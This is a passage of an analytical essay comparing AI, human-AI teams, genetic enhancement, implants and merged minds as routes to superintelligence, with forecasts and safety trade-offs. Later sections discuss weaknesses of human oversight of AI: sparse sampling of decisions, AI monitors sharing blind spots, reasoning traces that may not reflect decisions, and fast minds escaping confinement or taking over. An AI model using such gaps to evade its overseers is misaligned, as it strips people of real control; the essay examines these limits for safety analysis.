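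The formula assumes that the human part stays the same however fast the machine's part becomes. In a LessWrong discussion, METR's Thomas Kwa and his readers considered what happens when AI makes coding much faster. If researchers spend half their time on other work, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding can only double their output. But people may change the proportions. One reader described testing more product ideas in code because it had become quick, while finding good ideas about as often as before. Someone who can run 50 quick tests may not need to think as hard about which one to run, so fast machine work can replace some human judgment without imitating it.

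METR's findings roughly indicate h in AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that the findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. If the formula applies, at most 1/1.7, or 59 percent, of the original work can still be proceeding at its old pace. Some of that is probably waiting for computer experiments to finish, so the human share would be smaller. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

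### People who only set the goals

Defenders of human-AI teams can reply that people might only need to set the goals, rather than do a tenth of the work. If someone spends an hour describing a project that would have taken people 10,000 hours, the team could finish it up to 10,000 times faster.

But that arrangement is pure AI under the definition used here, because the machines do all the thinking. A team that keeps people involved in the thinking has to work at close to their pace, and a team that escapes this limit has usually done so by removing them from the thinking. People who set goals may still have great power over what happens, but that doesn't make them part of the team's intelligence, just as deciding whether to have an operation doesn't make a patient part of the surgeon's skill.

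In practice, it can be hard to tell where setting goals ends and thinking begins. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's model Claude.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. He says he had Claude work with him on combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, then guided them both to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, Claude "far outpaced" him. In one step, the proof needed a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested making the chain as long as the square root of the range of numbers under study. Alpöge expected this to astonish other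 mathematicians.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that the proof required extensive human guidance and that current AI could not have found it alone. The first claim fits Alpöge's account. In choosing the direction, he did more than set a goal, and he was part of the system, at least in the early stages. The second claim is harder to support, because testing it would require running Claude without Alpöge. By Alpöge's description, the work began as amplification and came much closer to pure AI near the end.

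People also did little to check the proof. The organizations behind the proof checker Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it a day after its release. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version would be about 60,000 pages long. At ten pages an hour, reading it would take someone three working years.

The size of h therefore depends on what counts as finishing. If the aim is a correct proof, a machine can check it and h may be tiny. If the aim is for mathematicians to understand why the hypothesis is true, h is still large, though a shorter proof would reduce it. Marcus also points out that few other fields can check results so mechanically. In medicine or business, people may have to keep judging whether an answer is good, so human-AI teams could last longer there. They would also be slower than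 AI is in mathematics.

### When AI might arrive

How much the slower routes matter depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. Among the shorter forecasts, Lifland and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

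METR's assessment was their biggest reason. They had built a mathematical model of AI progress, and even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup this large by November 2026. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, the model predicted a superhuman AI researcher in February 2027. I trust that date less than their simpler extrapolations because the model had just been badly wrong.

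Their simpler extrapolations range from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a later forecast from Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, whose median for full automation is 2040. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50 percent. Full automation is harder than replacing AI researchers, so the gap between 2027 and 2040 overstates the disagreement between the two sides.

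They disagree mainly about what happens once AI does the research. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to find much better ways of using the computers they already have, and each improvement to speed up the next. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a long chain of improvements is too weak, and gives it a 10 to 20 percent chance of happening over the next three years. He has also shortened his forecasts. In an earlier interview, he told Patel that AI able to do all human work was about three decades away.

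Some forecasts are even shorter. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that many skeptics remain.

Forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics. In July, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before Alpöge's announcement they expected one around 2035. This is a reason to take the shorter forecasts seriously, though mathematics may be unusually easy for AI because machines can check the answers.

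The next table shows which kinds of amplification could make a difference before AI overtakes the best human researchers.

| AI overtakes them in | Could matter before then | Probably too late |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Human-AI teams and better-organized groups | New brain treatments and all genetic methods |
| 2040 | Also implants or treatments for adults, if one works by about 2030 | Embryos chosen today, who would be about 13 |
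| 2055 | Also embryos chosen today | Iterated embryo selection, whose first children might begin research in the 2060s |

A median of 2040 still leaves a substantial chance of a much later date. If the chance of full automation were the same every year, there would be a one in four chance that it hadn't happened by 2054, when a child born in 2027 would turn 27. So on Erdil's forecast, genetic enhancement could still matter, although the gains from today's embryo selection are small. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, genetic enhancement would matter only after a very long pause in AI development. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause and governments to reach an international agreement, but a pause of a few years would be too short for genetically enhanced children to grow up.

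### How the routes affect each other

The routes also speed each other up. Vinge expected advances in AI to help amplification, and vice versa. Bostrom argued in The Conversation that enhancing humans would lead machines to overtake them sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science.

Amplifying AI researchers might have a fairly small effect on when AI arrives. Research also needs computing power, so doubling researchers' productivity probably doesn't double the pace of progress. If the pace rises with the square root of their productivity, a treatment that made every AI researcher 20 percent more productive would speed up progress by about 10 percent. This would bring AI forward by about 15 months if it were otherwise 14 years away, and by about one month if it were one year away. A treatment that took ten years to develop would save much less time in the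 first case and none in the second.

Tools for amplifying people have already helped AI more directly. Hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, spent years building mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that lets mathematicians check their proofs in Lean. Marcus notes that Alpöge and Claude relied heavily on both mathlib and Lean. Work that began as help for mathematicians now also helps an AI that can outpace them.

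AI can help amplify humans, as the language models in speech implants already do. But it can speed up laboratory work much more than biological processes. If a genetic method needs five years of research and 20 years for the children to grow up, instant research would cut the total from 25 years to 20. If a treatment for adults needs five years of research and five of clinical trials, instant research would halve the total. Better AI therefore favors treatments for adults over changes to embryos.

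Whole brain emulation could gain even more, because much of the work involves tracing connections in images of brain slices and, in Bostrom's view, it would require very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. He also thought emulation research would probably produce brain-inspired AI before it produced a faithful copy of anyone's brain.

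## Would amplified humans or group minds be safer than AI?

The slower routes could still be worth taking if they were safer. Much of the danger from advanced AI comes from the difficulty of alignment, which means building an AI that has aims people would endorse and keeps them as it becomes more capable. Enhanced people would start with human aims, and they might be clever enough to solve the alignment problem for machines.

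*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the boldest claim, that any superhuman mind built like a human brain, even an emulation, would avoid the alignment problem entirely if it arrived before other superhuman AI. This is hard to accept for emulations. In The Conversation, Bostrom expected the first ones to be cruder than the brains they copied and to have a distorted version of a human mind. A more careful version of the argument concerns people only somewhat smarter than anyone alive.

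### Starting with people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are the best-known supporters of that version. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue in their book that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, they propose enhancing human researchers while AI development is halted.

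Yudkowsky and Soares think the alignment problem is solvable, but not by people as they are now. Scientists usually learn from their failures, but a failure with superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. The alchemists felt sure they were close to turning lead into gold, and couldn't tell that feeling from knowledge. Einstein, by contrast, worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice when they were fooling themselves and know whether a solution was ready to use.

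The hope of getting things right by thought alone goes well beyond the evidence. Einstein is the best example of someone who did so, but he also spent decades on a unified theory of physics that never worked.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for trusting enhanced people because humans come "pre-aligned". An enhanced researcher would have much the same brain and emotions as everyone else, and other people have some ability to tell who is kind. Yudkowsky and Soares would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and have them work in an institution with good incentives. They accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry, but argue that an enhanced person would still have only one body, depend on other people and live under the same laws as their neighbors.

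Benson-Tilsen gives further arguments in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). If millions of very gifted people were curing diseases and inventing things, there would be less reason to gamble on AI for the same benefits. Smarter AI developers might also find the dangers harder to ignore, especially if people obviously cleverer than them kept pointing these out. And good outcomes usually take more understanding than bad ones, just as healing a patient through surgery takes much more knowledge than cutting them open.

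### A plan that needs a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares say their plan requires halting AI development first. Enhanced researchers might need decades to solve alignment, and they would lose a race against companies that didn't wait for a solution.

Benson-Tilsen is slightly less strict. In a 2026 *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen accepts that changing embryos would be "almost totally useless" if AI capable of taking over the world came within 15 years, but argues that a longer wait is likely enough to matter. Suppose such AI has a chance p of arriving in any year if it hasn't arrived already, and that enhanced people would end the danger as soon as they were ready. Having them ready in 40 years instead of 50 would then prevent a catastrophe with probability:

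(1 − p)^40 − (1 − p)^50

The first term is the chance that the AI hasn't arrived after 40 years, and the second is the chance that it hasn't arrived after 50. The difference is the chance that it arrives between years 40 and 50.

| Chance of arrival each year (p) | Chance of no arrival in 40 years | Catastrophes prevented by being ready 10 years sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 8.2 percentage points |
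| 5% | 13% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 1.0 point |
| 30% | Less than one in a million | Almost none |

Benson-Tilsen gives the 5 and 10 percent cases. The shortest forecasts in the previous section are closer to the last row or beyond it. A halt that cut the yearly chance from 30 percent to 2 percent would make a nearly worthless project valuable, so the proposal depends heavily on one. Even the 8 points are too high, because the formula assumes that AI would always be catastrophic and that enhanced people would always succeed.

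Benson-Tilsen expects methods for adults to take decades as well. Researchers have data linking genes to intelligence but nothing comparable for drugs and implants, so they would have to test a drug or implant, wait months or years for the result, and try again.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that a halt needs a plan for what to do with the time. That seems right, but enhancement could make the halt harder to keep. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen's own list of reasons the project might backfire, distinguishes "red" from "blue" AI research. Red research scales up proven ideas in large data centers, which governments can find and close. Blue research looks for new ideas and may need only an ordinary computer. Extra intelligence would probably speed up blue research more, because it depends more on difficult ideas. Enhanced children born during a halt could therefore grow up to find ways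 around it. Benson-Tilsen doesn't endorse every argument on the list, but this one is a serious problem for a plan that needs the halt to last for decades.

### Vinge's "rather sinister elite"

Vinge worried that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", because millions of years of evolution have taught humans to treat competition as deadly. Much of that deadliness no longer serves a purpose, since the losers in modern competition can often copy the winners or join them. A mind built from scratch might not inherit this attitude, and so might be gentler.

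It might, but it could also have almost any other aims. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* outlines the book's arguments, including the claim that a system's intelligence does little to determine its aims. Human motives cover a narrower range, which includes sympathy as well as cruelty. Today's AI also isn't really built from scratch in Vinge's sense, because its developers train it on human writing, which is full of rivalry, and then reward it for succeeding.

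The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the most detailed case against enhancement in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025). Developers can choose an AI's training data, read much of its reasoning, pause it, restore an earlier version and copy a version that behaves well. They can't do any of this with a person. We also know that humans can scheme, lie and pretend to accept what they're taught, and that power tends to make them worse. Millidge argues that if we can't align a machine under such favorable conditions, we have no hope of aligning enhanced people.

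Some of these advantages are less reliable than others. Reading an AI's written reasoning helps only if it reflects how the AI makes decisions, and a more capable AI may not need to write anything down. Operators can pause a system only while they control it.

Millidge counts the variety among humans as a disadvantage, because each enhanced person would have to be trustworthy separately, but it is also a protection. Suppose each of 1,000 enhanced people has an independent 1 percent chance of being ruthless. About ten probably will be, but the other 990 or so would have similar abilities and could notice and oppose them. If a company instead runs 1,000 copies of an AI model that has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, there is a 99 percent chance that all the copies are safe and a 1 percent chance that all are dangerous. Which situation is better depends on whether ten people could do irreversible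 harm before the others stopped them.

A group mind with a single set of aims would be more like the copies. Ordinary groups seem safer in this respect because their members can refuse an order, resign or tell a journalist, while a merged mind might have no independent member left to do so.

### Would enhanced people keep their values?

Larger enhancements would probably change people's values more. Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers slightly more capable than the best who have lived, and don't expect them to remain human-like while becoming vast superintelligences. Vinge considered the larger change. He thought a mind that lived indefinitely would have to keep growing, and asked what fellow-feeling it could have with the person it had once been.

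Values change even without enhancement. Millidge points out that most past societies would consider ours a moral disaster, and preferring our own values doesn't show that we're right. Millidge also thinks that people learn most of their morality from culture, through language, so AI can learn it too. Language models do understand human morality well, but this doesn't show that AI would act on it, because someone can understand a moral rule without caring about it, as a con artist does.

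Enhancement could also raise intelligence more than wisdom, because IQ is much easier to measure and therefore easier to select for. *HIA and X-risk part 2* compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. One reply to *New cause area*, a 2026 forum post about human intelligence amplification, suggests pairing research on intelligence with moral enhancement, such as increasing people's empathy. That would require agreement on which moral traits to increase, and genetic scores for those traits that worked far outside the normal range.

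### Access, consent and power

Supporters of enhancement disagree about who should get it. Yudkowsky and Soares would rely partly on choosing altruistic people. Benson-Tilsen assumes open access, because restricting the technology to people someone judged to be good would be impractical and ethically fraught. A small, chosen group is the kind of elite Vinge feared, while open access would also enhance people whom selection for altruism would have excluded.

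Benson-Tilsen argues that wide access to enhancement would help the majority keep dangerous minorities in check, but access would have to be wide from early on. Embryo screening is still expensive, and a family that waits ten years for the price to fall will have a child ten years younger than the first enhanced children. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that this early group could form a close community, share the same mistakes and persuade everyone else to trust them too much. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions* adds that changing embryos' genes could bring new forms of inequality, discrimination and eugenics.

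An embryo can't consent to an experiment on its brain the way an adult can. No child chooses its genes, but making a child with a particular job in mind would be new. Someone created to solve the alignment problem might prefer to be a musician, so planners who respect that person's freedom can't count on their help.

*The principle of genomic liberty* proposes that parents should have the right to choose their children's genomes, with some exceptions. This would protect families from a government that wanted to breed a certain kind of citizen, but it wouldn't protect children from their parents. A reader of *Genomic emancipation* worried that parents who could choose a child's personality would use this to make the child share their values. The reader later decided that whole lineages were very unlikely to become locked into one ideology, but kept the original worry. Moral enhancement raises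 the same problem, because it would deliberately shape what a child cares about.

With implants and linked brains, whoever ran the connection would have much of the power. BrainNet's receivers were slow to discount false messages, and linked language models often wrongly identified a partner's priority as their own. If people made the same error, an operator could give them a new goal without their noticing. An operator could also threaten to cut off someone who relied on the device to speak or do their job. A company can already pressure its employees, but they can go home and think it over.

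### Smarter people and earlier machines

Bostrom thought that enhancing people would bring machine superintelligence sooner, yet he still called it perhaps the most attractive path. In The Conversation, he argued that it would be better on balance for "a more competent breed of human" to oversee the transition, even if it came somewhat earlier. The argument has four premises:

1. Machine superintelligence will probably come whether or not anyone enhances people.
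2. Smarter people would bring it sooner.
3. Smarter people would handle it more safely.
4. The benefit of better handling would outweigh the loss of time to prepare.

The argument applies differential technological development, a policy that Bostrom proposed for technology in general. *Differential technological development* quotes his definition, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. This policy could help even if someone will eventually develop every possible technology, because the order in which technologies arrive can matter. For example, a vaccine does far more good if it arrives a year before a dangerous virus than if it arrives a year after.

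The policy doesn't by itself settle what to do about enhancement, which belongs in both categories. According to the outline of Bostrom's book, enhancement is dangerous insofar as it leads to superintelligence and protective insofar as it helps people control it. Bostrom's support for enhancement also seems to depend on circumstances. In *Superintelligence*, he describes a wise and secure world government that could take its time, and lists human enhancement among the technologies it might delay.

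Recent progress in AI strongly supports the first premise, unless governments agree on a long halt. The second premise is also plausible, although enhancement may now come too late to change the date much.

Evidence on the third premise is mixed. Benson-Tilsen supports it with a "reversal test", a method that Bostrom helped to develop. Making everyone less intelligent presumably wouldn't reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest, so more intelligence probably reduces the risk. But the first step is doubtful, because if smarter people would build dangerous AI sooner, less intelligent people would build it later, or perhaps never. Today's level could also be special because laws and institutions have adapted to it.

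A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* argued that intelligence may do little to improve people's judgment about which problems matter most. Several million people probably have IQs above 145, and almost none of them work on the risks of AI. This is some evidence for the claim, but most people at every level of ability have other jobs, and many very intelligent people may have considered the risks and judged them smaller than the commenter does.

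The fourth premise depends on which kind of research speeds up more. In the earlier example, a treatment that made AI researchers 20 percent more productive brought AI forward from 14 years away to about 12.8. If it also made safety researchers 20 percent more productive, they would complete 15.3 years' worth of work at their old pace before AI arrived, instead of 14, so the world would be better prepared even though AI came sooner. If it made them only 5 percent more productive, they would complete 13.4 years' worth, and the world would be less prepared than without the treatment.

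So enhancement helps, in this simple model, if it speeds up safety work more than it speeds up AI. It might, because AI progress also needs computing power, which smarter researchers alone don't provide. But *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives reasons to expect the opposite. AI developers can run many experiments at once and quickly see what works, while the hardest alignment problems may appear only in systems that are already dangerous. Alignment research may also depend more on patience and on doubting one's own ideas, which IQ doesn't measure well. Nobody has measured how much enhancement would speed up either kind of work, so the fourth premise is a guess.

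### Having the final say

Having a person approve every important decision may be a simple way to keep a human-AI team safe, even if the AI is cleverer, but only if that person has real control. The right to approve or refuse a decision gives them only formal authority. To have real control, they must also notice when something is wrong, know what to do instead and have time to do it.

Current training methods already depend on this ability. People rate an AI's answers, and training makes the answers they like more common. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* warns that this will probably fail for superhuman models, because people won't be able to judge their work reliably. People could still reject a plan they didn't understand, but they couldn't tell whether it was bad.

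The number of decisions to check is also a problem. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a day, five of them harmful, and a person checks 100 at random. If the person recognizes half of the harmful decisions they see, they have about a 2.5 percent chance of catching any that day. If enhancement lets them check 200 decisions and recognize nine in ten of the harmful ones they see, the chance rises only to about 9 percent.

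Other AI systems could flag suspicious decisions for the person to check. This would be much better than picking decisions at random, and AI companies have planned to support human supervision in this way. But if the supervising AI has the same blind spots as the AI it supervises, the person may never see the decisions that most need checking.

Speed makes this harder still. Vinge doubted that people could confine a mind that thought a million times faster than they did. Such a mind would have the equivalent of more than 11 days to plan in the second it took a supervisor to become suspicious.

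Competition can then lead people to give up even the checks that work. Suppose two companies use the same AI to negotiate contracts. One has a lawyer review every offer, which takes an hour, while the other lets the AI reply at once and wins more business. The first company finds that its lawyers have rarely changed anything, so it reviews only the largest contracts, and later only a sample. Each step looks reasonable, but if the AI makes a ruinous mistake once in 10,000 contracts, there is a 90 percent chance that the last 1,000 reviews found none.

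Vinge expected competition to defeat stricter safeguards as well. He thought any built-in rules strong enough to make a superhuman mind safe would also make it clearly less capable, so people would prefer the more dangerous versions. For the same reason, he thought a ban would only ensure that someone else got the technology first. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, since countries do restrict some useful technologies, and a safer product sometimes sells better. But it describes the pressure on human-machine teams well, including the lawyers, who still have the authority to stop contracts but no longer read most of them.

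### Who could stop, and what could they undo?

The routes differ in who could call a halt once something had gone wrong, and in how much that person could put right.

| Route | Who could stop it | What they could reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Pure AI | Its operators, or a government that controls the data centers | The model itself, but not copies that others hold or harm already done |
| Human-AI teams | Employers and users | The division of work, if people still have the skills |
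| Genetic enhancement | Parents, clinics and governments, before birth | Nothing in a living person |
| Implants | The user, the surgeon or the manufacturer | Most of the connection, with some surgical risk |
| Ordinary groups | Members, owners and courts | Rules and membership |
| Merged minds | Each person before joining; unclear afterwards | Unknown |

Pure AI looks surprisingly good here because an operator can delete a model that misbehaves, which is much of Millidge's point. Millidge asks whether, if a tenth of a group of enhanced people turned out to be plotting to take over, we would execute the plotters, imprison them for life or try to change their minds by force. They would have rights, as they should, and a decent society couldn't treat them as a failed experiment.

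On the other hand, an AI can do far more before anyone decides to stop it. An enhanced child would take years to become dangerous, so society would have time to notice early signs and stop making such changes. Editing embryos would create a longer-lasting problem than selecting them, because later generations inherit the edits (McConnell and Blasimme, 2019).

The slow pace protects people only if the numbers stay small. Millidge very roughly estimates that a mature industry could produce an enhanced child for $100,000. At that price, a trillion dollars a year, comparable to spending on AI data centers, would pay for 10 million children a year. By the time the first turned 20, there would be about 200 million. Waiting to see how the first few thousand turned out would be much safer, but it would add a generation's delay.

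### Where researchers, companies and governments stand

Yudkowsky and Soares invite biologists, investors and policymakers to work on enhancement, and suggest that smarter people could also help design treaties and other rules for AI. They don't ask supporters of a halt to agree about enhancement. Millidge estimates that large-scale enhancement could begin in 15 to 30 years, but that its full effects are at least 40 to 50 years away because the children would have to grow up first, and thinks enhancement will matter mainly if AI stalls or strict regulation holds it back. The reply to *New cause area* instead proposes making AI safe first, then using it to develop enhancement.

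Vesoulis's *Unnatural Selection* reports that prominent figures in Silicon Valley are already funding companies that aim to optimize embryos, mostly to prevent disease but also for traits such as intelligence. It also reports that some people present this as an answer to the risks of AI. Neuralink's answer is to connect people to AI instead of keeping them ahead of it.

Many governments have been stricter about embryos than about AI. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns on these issues, says that more than 40 countries formally prohibit changing the genes of embryos, eggs or sperm to alter future children. American companies openly sell embryo selection, which doesn't change any genes. No major government has ordered a halt in AI development long enough for children enhanced by either method to grow up.
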